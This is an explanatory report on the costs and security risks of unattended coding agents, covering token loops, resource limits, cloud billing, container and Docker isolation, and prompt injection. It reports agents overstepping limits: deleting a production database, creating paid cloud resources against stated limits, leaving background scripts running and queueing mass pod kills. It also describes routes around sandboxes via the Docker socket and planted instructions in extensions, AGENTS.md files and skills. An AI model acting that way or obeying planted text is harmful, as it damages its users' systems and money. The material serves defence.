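If each round adds 2,000 tokens to the context and the model rereads the whole context every round, it reads 2.55 million tokens in 50 rounds and 40.2 million in 200, which is nearly 16 times as many tokens for four times as many rounds.

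Providers soften this with caching. They store the processed transcript for a short time and charge much less for reading it again. In Zivtech's *The Economics of Claude Code, Two Months Later*, a consultancy puts the cost of a round with a 100,000-token transcript on Anthropic's Opus model at about $0.05 if the text is still in the cache and $0.63 if it isn't. At those prices, the two sessions would cost roughly this much, leaving out the model's own output:

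| Rounds | Tokens read | Cost if the cache always works | Cost if it never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.55 million | $1.90 | $16 |
| 200 | 40.2 million | $22 | $250 |

Caching makes the long session about 11 times cheaper, but its cost still rises much faster than the number of rounds.

Compressing the transcript slows the growth in the number of tokens the model reads. If the harness replaces the transcript with a 10,000-token summary after every 50 rounds, the model reads about 12 million tokens in 200 rounds instead of 40.2 million. But an agent that needs a detail missing from the summary has to look it up again. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool output raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra rounds working out what was missing and rereading it.

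### Paying more for failed work

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured token use on 500 real software issues. They ran the OpenHands harness with eight models and gave each model four attempts at every issue. The agents used over 1,000 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only model whose costs they broke down, rereading cached text was the largest cost at every stage.

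When the same model attempted the same issue several times, the most expensive attempt cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and up to 30 times as much in extreme cases. The success rate rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the more expensive attempts, agents more often reopened and re-edited files.

All eight models failed on 100 of the issues, and they generally used more tokens on these than on the 230 they all solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi-K2. Bai and colleagues think the models probably can't reliably recognise when a task is beyond them, so they keep exploring and retrying. A developer watching the session could stop it, but an unattended agent may continue until it reaches a limit.

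That limit is hard to set in advance. When Bai and colleagues asked the agents to inspect the project and predict their own token use, the predictions correlated weakly or moderately with actual use (0.39 at best) and were usually too low. Experts' time estimates were also a poor guide, as 6.7% of the issues they expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average issue rated at over an hour. Newer models may use fewer tokens or predict their use better, but the harness still has to send them the transcript.

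Some waste comes from weak programming. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes research by Wu, Anderson and Guha in which models working in less familiar languages repeatedly wrote code that didn't compile, and sometimes kept revising solutions that already passed. The harness also affects waste. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites a 2.5-fold difference in cost per finished feature between harnesses using the same model. The share of function-completion runs flagged for wasting resources ranged from 0% to 35% in the benchmark by Do and colleagues.

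Developers can reduce the waste by planning the work better. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that a careful task description substantially cuts token use on some tasks. *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* recommends having the agent run quick code checks locally, because catching an error there is cheaper than pushing the code and reading the logs of a failed build.

### Loops that nobody stops

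An agent can also spend a lot of money while it waits. *This Slash Command Was Quietly Costing Me $800 a Day*, a first-hand account from Kilo, which makes a coding agent, describes a command the developer had written. It told the agent to commit and push the code, open a pull request (a proposal to merge the change) and "babysit" it. While the automated tests ran, the agent kept checking whether they had finished. Each check added to the transcript, so the next one cost more.

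In the worst session, the agent made 496 requests costing $182.99, an average of 37 cents each. The last 80 minutes were mostly status checks, and the transcript peaked at 1.3 million tokens. The developer tracked spending by session but noticed nothing wrong until the daily total passed $800. Permission prompts would not have helped much, because each check was harmless and looked cheap.

Waiting longer between checks reduces the number of requests but can lose the cache discount. In *I accidentally burned ~$6,000 of Claude usage overnight with one command*, procrastinator_eng describes telling Claude Code to check some open pull requests every 30 minutes, then forgetting about it. The loop ran 46 times over 26 hours. Cached text expired after about five minutes, so every check began by processing the whole transcript again at the higher price. By hour 20, the transcript had reached about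 800,000 tokens.

This explanation covers only part of the $6,000 bill, because processing 800,000 uncached tokens 46 times would cost about $230 at Zivtech's prices. Each check may have taken several rounds, and procrastinator_eng later added that loops were running in several sessions at once. A long analytics session also added to the bill.

Two automated systems can also run up a bill by repeatedly triggering each other. In an account reposted as YouMind's *I Accidentally Spent 1.5 Million Yen on Claude*, an automatic reviewer examined the code after every push. A coding agent responded to the comments and pushed its fixes, which triggered another review. The organisation's costs for the month passed $10,000 in little more than a day, and the developer noticed only when the total approached the organisation's spending limit. The developer concluded that a person should have confirmed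 each cycle.

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such loops in the source code of 6,549 agent projects, not all of them coding agents. The study's program traces paths that lead from a model's output back to another model or tool call, then checks whether a limit covers the whole path. It flagged 74 possible runaway loops, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them across 47 projects.

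In one project, the program kept calling the model as long as the model requested web searches. Each search result made the next prompt longer, and only the model's output could end the loop. Many agent frameworks include a limit on the number of rounds, but developers had left it out, set it wrongly or applied it to a different part of the program.

The 47 projects are 0.7% of the total, but the true share is probably higher because the search covered only loops visible in the code. It couldn't find agents that keep trying without making progress. However, a loop that could run forever may never have done so.

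### The developer's own machine

The model usually runs on the provider's computers, so most of the load on the developer's machine comes from the commands the agent starts. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this load in 144 Claude Code task runs with two models. The harness used about 185 MB of memory, and running tests or installing packages typically raised this to between 500 MB and 2 GB. Many bursts lasted only a second or two. In the most extreme run, memory peaked at 4,060 MB but averaged 264 MB.

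Most modern laptops can handle one agent at a time. A developer running eight, each peaking at 4 GB of memory, could briefly need 32 GB. The processor was much less of a constraint in these tests, with use averaging 13% of a single core or less.

Agents also add to the load by repeating tests. Zheng and colleagues found at least three consecutive runs of the same test command in 85% of tasks with one model and 97% with the other, and the longest series had 56 runs. Many of these repeats may be normal, since developers also rerun tests after each change. But memory sometimes accumulated from one attempt to the next, by up to 502 MB. Disk space can run out too, as the container images (the packaged files that containers start from) for 111 of the tasks took up 456 GB.

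An agent that notices a problem may still react badly. In one report collected by Hasan and Biswas, an agent detected a process using 401% of a processor, the equivalent of four cores at full load, and then started more servers in the background. Starting a server is a common step in debugging a web application, but here it added to the load.

Background processes can also outlast the task. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tried to draw agents into endless loops. One agent handed a monitoring job to two shell scripts with no stopping condition and declared the setup complete. Scripts like these use no model tokens, so a token limit doesn't stop them, and the developer may discover them only when the machine slows down.

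### Limits on containers

A container does not restrict an agent's use of processor time or memory unless somebody sets limits. By default, according to Docker's *Resource constraints*, a container can use as much of both as the host's kernel allows. If a Linux host runs out of memory, the kernel starts killing processes to free some, and killing the wrong one can bring down the whole system.

Developers can limit a container's memory with `--memory`, its processor use with `--cpus`, and its number of processes with `--pids-limit`. The process limit stops a faulty script that keeps launching copies of itself. None of these options limits disk space. If the host has swap space, which is disk space used as a substitute for memory, a container with a 4 GB memory limit can by default use another 4 GB of swap. Setting `--memory-swap` to the same value as `--memory` prevents this.

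Limits on individual processes are less reliable. In the experiments for *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026), programs written by Codex occasionally requested enormous amounts of memory. The researchers capped each process at about 5.7 GB to protect the host, which had 64 GB and ran up to 18 sessions at once. The cap stops a single runaway program, but a dozen processes near the cap could still have exhausted the host's memory.

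Strict resource limits make agents less reliable. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compared one model's results on the same benchmark under six resource settings. When the system killed any container that exceeded the recommended amount, 5.8% of tasks failed because of the infrastructure. That rate was 2.1% with three times the recommended amount and 0.5% with no limit. The agent's success rate was also about six percentage points higher with no limit than under the strict setting, partly because it could install large packages and run heavier tests.

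A developer with a few agents can avoid most of these failures by setting the memory limit well above the expected peak. Docker doesn't reserve memory up to the limit, so a high limit wastes none while the agent is idle. Cloud companies that run many agents on one machine are less able to set high limits. For them, Zheng and colleagues propose setting limits for each command, so that when a test run uses too much memory, the system can slow it down instead of killing the agent and losing its session.

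### Cloud services that keep charging

Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked Claude Code to set up Azure cloud infrastructure for a development dataset. The agent didn't check how large the dataset was, what the options cost or what already existed in the account. It chose a business-grade database at $375 a month for 35 MB of data and created duplicate application services and storage accounts. The developer found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for a setup that should have cost about $30.

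The database alone accounts for $2,250 of that. Nothing failed during the session, so the agent had no error to correct. A cloud service typically confirms that it has created a database without stating what the database will cost over the next six months, and the agent is no longer running by the time the charges add up.

Telling an agent to avoid costs does not always prevent them. *AI School Fees* (Khan, 2026) describes an agent that exceeded Azure's free allowance even though Khan had written in several project documents that his application must stay within it. The allowance for his database was 1,000 request units per second. In February 2026, the agent wrote a setup script that reserved 400 units for each of ten collections of records, in both the live database and a development copy, for a total of 8,000. Khan found out from billing alerts 15 days later.

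Khan switched to shared capacity and removed the development copy. In March, as part of a 3,425-line change to something else, the agent restored the code that could recreate the copy. Khan's title describes this as the second time agents burned through his budget, but his figures show that the reserved capacity stayed within the free allowance. He then changed the program so that it crashes if anyone points it at a development database in the cloud.

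A restriction in the cloud account is stronger than a check in the program, because an agent that can edit the program can also edit the check. Administrators can deny the agent's login the right to create paid resources, or set a policy that rejects expensive types of database. But somebody still has to delete the resources an agent has already created. An unattended agent is a poor choice for this job, because Grigorev's agent deleted the production database of his course platform while removing duplicate resources.

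### What caps and alerts miss

Limiting the number of rounds helps control token costs because long sessions are disproportionately expensive. But an agent that opens a huge log file can use far more tokens in the same number of rounds. A limit may also fail to stop a repeating command. procrastinator_eng found that Claude Code's `max_turns` setting restricted the actions within each check but not the number of checks. The command would have expired on its own only after seven days.

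A time limit would have stopped that loop, but an agent that works fast or starts several other agents can still spend a lot within an hour. For recurring jobs, developers can also give the agent a stopping condition, such as "until all pull requests are merged or three hours have passed". This depends on the model following the instruction, so it works best alongside a limit that the harness enforces. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* advises using smaller, faster models for routine work, which makes each round cheaper but doesn't end the loop.

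A spending cap limits the loss if it is low enough and actually stops spending. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, interviewed Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio. Jenkins had set his prepaid balance to refill by $1,000 whenever it ran out, so it didn't work as a cap. He checked his usage over dinner and found that a weekend of coding had cost $1,000. He was directing some of this work from his phone, and he attributes part of the waste to conversations that drifted. In the review loop, the organisation had a cap, but it was high enough to allow a five-figure loss.

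Usage dashboards can be too slow to replace a cap. According to procrastinator_eng, Anthropic's dashboard lagged by several days and showed only a fraction of the spending when the email about the usage limit arrived.

Token caps don't limit cloud charges and can add to them. If an agent creates temporary servers for a test and reaches its cap before deleting them, the servers keep running. A separate script that deletes temporary resources after a fixed time avoids this, because it works whether or not the agent finishes.

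After his first incident, Khan set a monthly Azure budget of $300, with alerts at 50%, 80% and 100%. An Azure budget sends notifications but doesn't switch anything off by itself. If the account had no other costs, the $375-a-month database would have triggered the first alert at $150, after about 12 days, which is much better than six months. A forgotten server costing $100 a month would never trigger an alert on its own. An agent that started dozens of large servers overnight could spend far more than $300 before the charges appeared and somebody read the email.

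## What does a container protect, and what changes when the agent can start containers itself?

A coding agent in a container can't delete the developer's home directory if that directory isn't in the container. Most practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues were more willing to grant permissions in an isolated environment. But a container protects only what stays outside it, and an agent needs some things inside to do its work. The riskiest thing to give the agent is control of Docker, the program many developers use to run containers.

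### How a container isolates an agent

According to Docker's security documentation, Linux kernel features called namespaces give a container its own processes, network connections and file tree, so a program inside can't see or affect programs on the host. Control groups, a separate kernel feature, limit memory and processor time but don't protect data.

Docker also withholds many of an administrator's powers. An agent may be root inside its container, but by default it can't mount a disk or load new code into the kernel. If the agent that tried to delete a file named `~` had been working in a container, it would have emptied the container's home directory, and the developer could have started a new container.

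Containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let a program break out. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, a guide from a team testing ways to confine agents, notes that such escapes have happened. An agent that mistypes a path is very unlikely to cause one. The shared kernel matters more with malicious packages, or with an agent that looks for ways around an obstacle. AI laboratories, including Anthropic, have reported agents leaving test environments.

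Namespaces have been widely used since 2008, and the weak point is more often a newer component. In Anthropic's products, the standard isolation software proved reliable, but a network filter the company wrote itself failed.

### What stays exposed in a well-made container

Developers usually give an agent its project by mounting the project folder, which makes it appear inside the container while the files stay on the host. The agent then works on the real files, so anything it deletes there is deleted from the host too.

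Mounted files can also carry code out of the container. Docker's *Isolation layers*, which describes how the company's Docker Sandboxes product separates agents from the host, warns that some project files run on the host during ordinary work. Git runs scripts called hooks when the developer commits or pushes, code editors can start tasks when a project opens, and settings files for coding agents can launch commands. A faulty script that did no harm in the container could therefore run later on the host with all the developer's permissions. Hooks are easy to miss because they don't appear in `git diff`, the usual command for reviewing changes. Docker advises developers to treat the files as they would a pull request from an untrusted contributor.

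Links between folders are another weak point, as they were when an agent's script deleted 48,218 files. Docker Sandboxes does not follow symbolic links that lead out of the project. But a hard link is a second name for the same file, so the agent can change a file outside the project if the project contains a hard link to it.

Docker's clone mode avoids these problems by mounting the project read-only and having the agent work on a private copy. The agent's changes reach the host only when the developer fetches them. The agent can still read the whole project folder, including files that Git doesn't track, such as the `.env` file where many projects keep passwords.

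An agent also needs credentials, at least for its model provider and often for GitHub. If the developer passes keys as environment variables, the programs the agent starts can usually read them. Docker Sandboxes can keep the keys on the host, where a proxy adds them to outgoing requests. The agent then can't leak the keys, but it can still use them. By default, Docker Sandboxes also forwards the developer's SSH agent, the program that holds SSH keys. These keys stay on the host too, but any program in the sandbox can ask to log in with them, so the harm it can do depends on what the keys give access to.

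An open network route lets the agent act on anything it has credentials for. If PocketOS's agent had run in a container that held the token it found and could reach Railway, it could still have deleted the database. Blocking all network access would have prevented the deletion, but it would also have stopped the agent from downloading libraries or reaching a model hosted elsewhere.

Most developers need a list of allowed addresses, and such a list can permit more than it appears to. Docker's default list includes `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services besides AI models. A third party reported a similar problem to Anthropic in Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work. Cowork has to reach Anthropic's servers, and Claude followed instructions planted in a file and uploaded the user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed this because it checked only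 the destination, which was on the list. Anthropic now thinks of each allowed address as granting access to every function available there.

The Cambridge team starts each sandbox with a short list of common development services and keeps any additions in the project's repository, so a colleague sees each new address during code review. Exceptions kept only on one engineer's machine can build up unnoticed.

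### Control of Docker is control of the host

Many development tasks involve starting containers. An agent may need a temporary database for its tests, or it may have to package an application as a container image. If it needs only a database, the developer can start one beforehand and give the agent its address. But an agent that has to build and run images needs access to Docker itself.

The `docker` command sends requests to the Docker daemon, a background program that creates the containers and normally runs as root. The requests usually go through a socket, a special file that programs use to communicate. Docker's security documentation warns that "only trusted users should be allowed to control your Docker daemon", because anyone who can send it requests can give a container access to any folder on the host.

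An agent confined to a container can get around its confinement if it has access to the host's Docker socket. It can have the daemon start a second container with the host's entire filesystem mounted inside, which the daemon has the rights to do. Programs in the second container can then change any file on the host. Giving an agent the host's socket therefore cancels its own container's protection, however strict the other settings are. Docker's *Advanced configurations* adds that such an agent can start or stop any container and access volumes, where containers keep lasting data.

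An agent can do damage this way without trying to escape. The daemon looks up folder names on the host, so an agent that mounts `/data` for a test gets the host's `/data`, not the folder of that name in its own container. A command that deletes all unused volumes applies to the whole machine and may erase another project's database if the developer has temporarily removed the container that used it. The new containers run beside the agent's container, so the agent's memory limit doesn't cover them.

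The same applies to an agent that runs directly on the developer's machine. If a developer on Linux can use the ordinary daemon without a password, every program running under that account in effect has root access. More than half of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they would never grant an agent root access, but some may have done so without realising it. On a Mac or a Windows PC, Docker Desktop runs the daemon in a virtual machine, so the agent gets root access to the virtual machine and not to the computer itself, though it can still reach any folders the two share.

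Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't solve the problem, because `docker` doesn't work inside it. Anthropic's sandboxing guide suggests adding `docker` to a list of commands that run outside the sandbox, and warns that letting sandboxed commands use Docker's socket would effectively give them access to the host.

### Four arrangements compared

The table compares four ways of confining an agent. A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts faster than a conventional one.

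| Arrangement | What the agent can do | What a mistake can reach | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container without access to a daemon | Edit, build and test code, but not start containers | Mounted files, and services it can reach and log in to | Medium to high setup effort |
| Container with the host's daemon | Start, stop and delete any container on the host | The whole host, if it runs Linux | Almost no extra effort |
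| Daemon without administrator rights | Start containers with the rights of one user account | Everything that account can reach | More setup, slower networking, some missing features |
| MicroVM with its own daemon | Start any container inside the microVM | Shared files, and services it can reach and log in to | More memory and disk space |

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates the setup effort as medium for a ready-made development container, medium to high for a custom one, and high for a virtual machine. However, products such as Docker Sandboxes do much of the virtual machine setup.

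Docker's *Rootless mode* describes how to run the daemon and its containers without administrator rights. An agent that controls this daemon can't change system files that the account running it couldn't change. But if the daemon runs under the developer's own account, the agent can use it to mount the developer's home directory, including SSH keys. Running the daemon under a separate account with no personal files would prevent this. The developer also has to shut down the ordinary daemon or block the agent's access to it.

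Rootless mode requires helper programs and a reserved block of at least 65,536 user IDs. According to Docker's *Troubleshooting*, networking is generally slower, and some features are missing, including networks that span several machines. On systems with an older version of control groups, Docker ignores memory and processor limits in this mode. A developer who switches to rootless mode to reduce the agent's rights could therefore lose the protection against runaway processes.

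Developers can also run a second daemon inside the agent's container (Docker-in-Docker). Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) objects that this requires elevated privileges, which undermine the container's isolation.

A microVM has its own kernel. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, separates the microVM from the host. In Docker Sandboxes, the agent can act as root and use every Docker command, because its Docker daemon controls only the containers inside the microVM. If the agent deletes the wrong volume, it destroys a test database that the developer can rebuild. To break out of the microVM, it would have to defeat the hypervisor, which the Cambridge team considers a materially stronger barrier than the one around a container.

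Docker's article concludes that with microVMs "there is no tradeoff", but Docker's *Architecture* says they use more resources in exchange for isolation. Each sandbox runs its own daemon and stores its own container images. Five agents that each need the same 2 GB image would download it five times and use 10 GB of disk space. Docker says microVMs start in seconds, so storage is probably a bigger burden than the startup delay.

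By default, deleting the sandbox doesn't undo an agent's changes to the project files, because `sbx run` mounts the current folder with write access. This is an exception to the article's claim that if an agent goes off track, the developer can delete the sandbox and has nothing to roll back on the host. Local tool servers, which give an agent extra tools, are another exception because Docker runs them on the host. A server that starts containers uses the host's daemon, so adding one may reopen the route that the microVM was meant to close.

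Many companies install security software that watches for suspicious activity on employees' computers, but Anthropic found that this software couldn't monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but logs are less useful than live monitoring if an agent is doing damage overnight.

An ordinary container without the Docker socket protects well against the mistakes of an agent that never needs to start containers. If the agent does need to start them, only the microVM, of the four arrangements, gives it full use of Docker without exposing a user account on the host.

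### The design of Terok

Vyskočil and colleagues first assumed that a container would be enough to let an agent work unsupervised. They soon found further problems and built Terok, an open-source environment that combines a container with three other safeguards. They treat the agent, the text it reads and the code it writes as untrusted. They trust the host, its kernel and the isolation software, so escapes from the container are outside Terok's scope.

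Terok uses Podman, an alternative to Docker, to run each task in a separate container without administrator rights. Users can choose a microVM for stronger isolation, but that option is still experimental.

A firewall limits the container's outgoing connections to a list of allowed addresses, with a separate list for each task. When the agent tries to reach an address that isn't on the list, the developer gets a desktop notification and can allow or deny the connection. This works well while the developer is at the computer, but before an overnight run they have to anticipate which addresses the agent will need, or the run may stall.

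A credential vault keeps keys outside the container and inserts them into outgoing requests, much as Docker's proxy does. Vyskočil and colleagues point out that hiding the model provider's key is awkward because the agent itself needs it to authenticate.

Terok's most distinctive part is its Git gateway, a separate repository between the agent and the team's shared one. The agent can commit, branch and merge there without supervision, and its work reaches the shared repository only when the user forwards it. A force push would damage only the gateway's copy. Docker's clone mode brings along passwords in untracked files, but Terok doesn't, because it creates the gateway's copy from the shared repository instead of the developer's folder.

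The user reviews the finished result instead of each step, which saves time but makes each review larger. Vyskočil and colleagues admit that checking the code is not trivial, especially if an agent has hidden something in it. They report no speed measurements or tests of Terok against a misbehaving agent, so their argument for it relies on its design. They also don't discuss agents that need to start their own containers.

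### Why developers switch isolation off

Isolation often breaks legitimate work. In 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the sandbox either blocked something the agent needed or left files inside it unprotected. Sandboxes stopped agents from running test suites, building projects and using the GPU. Harnesses then typically offered to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox. After repeated offers, some users turned the sandbox off.

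A developer who removes the protection because one build failed also removes it for every later command. Allowing one extra folder or address would usually have been enough, but the developer would have had to work out why the build failed. Exceptions can also accumulate. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 16 of 21 agent systems let users set boundaries. They warn that each click on "always allow" widens those boundaries and that no system has a principled way of narrowing them again.

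If Claude Code's built-in sandbox can't start, for example because a Linux package is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. Nobody will see that warning during an unattended run. Developers can change one setting to make Claude Code stop instead, and another to prevent the agent from retrying blocked commands outside the sandbox.

When a sandbox fits the work, it can make an agent much less tiresome to supervise. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the built-in sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use, largely because commands inside the sandbox can run without approval. The figure doesn't measure how much damage the sandbox prevented. Other users may also see different results, since Anthropic's engineers may do different work and be better at configuring the tool.

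The built-in sandbox also covers less than a container. By default, commands inside it can read nearly every file on the computer, so the network restrictions are the main protection for an SSH key. The sandbox covers shell commands but not Claude Code's own file tools, separate tool servers or hooks. Anthropic says it is not enough on its own for fully unattended runs and recommends putting the whole harness inside a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox runtime. The 84% figure therefore applies to a lighter form of protection than Anthropic recommends for unattended runs.

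### A near miss across two thousand pods

Companies often run containers on a cluster of machines, usually with Kubernetes, which groups containers into units called pods. An agent with access to the cluster can start and stop containers on all of its machines.

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it reported that Claude had tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods during one long session at the company. Claude had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic doesn't say what Claude was trying to do or how much work the deletions would have destroyed. Training programs usually save their progress at intervals, so the company might have lost hours of computing on each job rather than all of it.

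A container or microVM around the agent would not have prevented this, because the agent sends commands to the cluster over the network, and the cluster carries out any that the agent's login permits. Auto mode worked here, but a login limited to the user's own pods would have been a useful second barrier.

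## Can an outsider turn an unattended agent against its owner?

A coding agent reads a lot of text that its user didn't write, including web pages, bug reports and library documentation. Anyone who can add to that text can hide instructions in it that the agent may follow, an attack called prompt injection. Researchers have shown repeatedly that this can work, even against agents with automated safeguards. Most published cases are demonstrations, but attackers have also targeted real users.

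### Why agents mistake text for orders

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts prompt injection with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the website's database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the form's contents separately from the command, so the database never treats them as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next.

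AI companies can train a model to prioritize its user's instructions, and a harness can label outside text as data. Both measures make attacks harder, but neither reliably separates instructions from data, so David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. OpenAI acknowledged this possibility in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

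David C advises developers to assume that an attacker can fool the model and to limit the damage with safeguards that don't depend on a model's judgement. One simple rule is to give a model no more access than the person whose text it is reading, so an agent reading a stranger's bug report would have only the access that stranger has.

### Three conditions for serious harm

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that an attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can send information out. His example is a set of GitHub tools that allowed all three. An attacker could write a public issue, and an agent that read it could copy information from the user's private projects into a public pull request.

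Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the last condition to include changing anything, because an attacker who wants to destroy data doesn't need to receive any. Meta advises giving an agent at most two of the three in one session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. Each choice has drawbacks for a coding agent.

| What the developer removes | How | What the agent can no longer do |
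|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Let the agent read only material from known authors | Search the web or work from public bug reports |
| Access to anything valuable | Use a disposable environment without credentials or private data | Deploy software or work on confidential code |
| A way to act or send data out | Block the network and hold all changes for review | Download libraries or push its work |

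Removing one condition helps no matter how persuasive the planted text is. An agent with no credentials can't leak them, even if it follows every planted instruction. A filter that looks for suspicious text is a weaker defense, because an attacker can keep rewording the instructions. Some vendors advertise that their filters catch 95% of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in security.

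In Meta's example of an agent with access to production systems, everything the agent reads is filtered by author to remove untrusted content. That could work inside a company but hardly in an open-source project, where strangers write many of the bug reports. An open-source project can more easily remove the agent's access to anything valuable, because its code is already public.

Developers can also limit a condition without removing it entirely. OpenAI lets Codex users choose which websites the agent may reach for each project, and warns that internet access risks prompt injection and leaked credentials. A short list of allowed sites gives an attacker fewer places to send stolen data, but the attack on Claude Cowork sent documents through an allowed address.

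Meta also suggests letting an agent browse the web first, then cutting its internet connection before it opens internal systems. This prevents data theft, but any text an attacker planted stays in the transcript and could still influence the agent, so the agent shouldn't be able to change those systems either.

### How planted instructions reach an agent

In *AI coding tools exploded in 2025*, Lazzaro (2025) recounts how a hacker that year added a prompt to the official extension for Amazon's Q coding assistant, instructing the agent to wipe users' files and disrupt their cloud services. The attack would have worked without sending any data out. The altered extension passed Amazon's verification and stayed public for two days. Amazon said that no customer resources were affected, and the hacker reportedly wanted only to embarrass the company.

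A more recent case involved the kind of file that agents read for standing instructions about a project. Marc David's *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026) relays a report from the company Forever Security, which found such a file in a customer's Downloads folder in October. The file contained instructions for coding agents to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran, but it couldn't find out how the file got there. In its own tests, the company used similar files to take control of both Codex and Claude Code.

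Text in a team's own tools isn't necessarily safe either. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, describes how hidden text in Microsoft's project-management service could steer an agent towards sensitive data that the developer had permission to see. An outsider without access to that data would only need to put text somewhere the agent will read it.

Even a model that always resists planted instructions can install a malicious package. Attackers publish such packages under names that resemble trusted ones, and Lazzaro reports that agents increasingly choose and install packages without anyone checking.

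### Malicious skill files

A skill is a folder of reusable instructions for an agent, sometimes with scripts. Developers download skills from public collections or copy them from colleagues. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied the risk of malicious skills in *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, working with Transurban, a toll-road company whose engineers had begun using coding agents. They point out that skills rarely go through the security checks that companies apply to software libraries.

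The researchers took 471 harmful Linux commands from a public library that security teams use to test their defences. Six language models wrote a harmless-sounding description for each command, which produced 2,826 malicious skills. Each skill presented its command as a routine part of setting up the project. The researchers then asked two agents to build a simple web application in a project containing one of these skills. The harness approved every action automatically, and each run lasted at most two minutes.

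They tested Gemini CLI with the model gemini-3-flash and Qwen Code with qwen3-coder-plus, and 5,629 runs produced usable results.

| Result | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed to run the harmful command | 95.5–96.1% | 71.6–74.0% |
| Agreed when the command would send data out | 95.5% | 38.5% |
| Agreed when the command would disrupt or destroy something | 87.9% | 56.2% |
| Recognised the command as a threat and declined | 0.6% | 3.4% |

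The agents rarely avoided an attack by recognising it. More often, they either never mentioned the harmful step or mentioned it but went on to write the application. In 74 runs, Qwen Code declined the step because it seemed irrelevant to the task. Yang and colleagues think this is why it did better against commands that send data out, which look out of place in a small web project.

These rates measure what the agents said they would do. The researchers confirmed only one case in which a harmful command ran, and they attribute this low count to the time limit and a restrictive sandbox. They count a stated intention as a successful attack because by then the attacker has persuaded the agent.

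Three small language models judged the transcripts by majority vote. On Qwen Code, they agreed no more often than chance would predict, and their individual rates were 22.4%, 72.3% and 94.8%. One of the researchers then labelled a sample without seeing the models' verdicts, which gave an estimate of 70.9%. The majority figure therefore seems a fair measure of intention.

It is doubtful that the rates Yang and colleagues found are a lower bound on actual damage. In every run, they asked the agent to look for available skills and carry out the necessary steps, which pushed it towards the trap. An agent may also announce a step and never take it. Yang and colleagues regard the rates as a lower bound on the risk because real attackers could use more elaborate disguises, but the study didn't cover Claude Code or Codex, and newer models may be harder to trick.

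The rates also don't measure how likely a developer is to encounter a malicious skill. Yang and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who examined 98,380 public skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630. A developer who picked ten at random would have a 1.6% chance of getting at least one malicious skill. The real risk could be higher, because attackers imitate well-known names to attract downloads.

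Yang and colleagues propose scanning each skill before an agent loads it, to check whether its commands match its description. They haven't measured how well this works. Any review also depends on the agent loading the version that was reviewed. In September 2026, researchers disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI didn't verify this for plugins, which are packages of extra features. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) explains that the agents requested the approved version but never checked that the code they received matched it.

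### The Trajectory Labs tests

The most favourable results come from tests that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, and published when it made auto mode the default. Trajectory Labs used 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or financial fraud.

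| Model and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Latest Claude models in bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access | 19.03% |

The two Codex rates correspond to 42 and 137 successes in 720 attempts, so auto-review stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. For Claude, the average in bypass mode amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts if it covers the same three models. Because the models themselves resisted almost every attack, auto mode had few successes to prevent. The test therefore provides little evidence about auto mode's effect, although Anthropic presents the results as evidence that it reduces the risk.

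A result of zero also leaves some uncertainty. Ten runs of one scenario tend to end the same way, so the number of scenarios matters more than the number of attempts. Even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample, zero successes would be consistent with the attack succeeding in up to about 4% of such scenarios.

The comparison with Codex needs some care, because Anthropic paid for the test and OpenAI is its main competitor. However, OpenAI's model ran at maximum reasoning effort and Anthropic's at the lower "high" setting. Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. Their absence may have hurt OpenAI more, because its model did worse on browser tasks.

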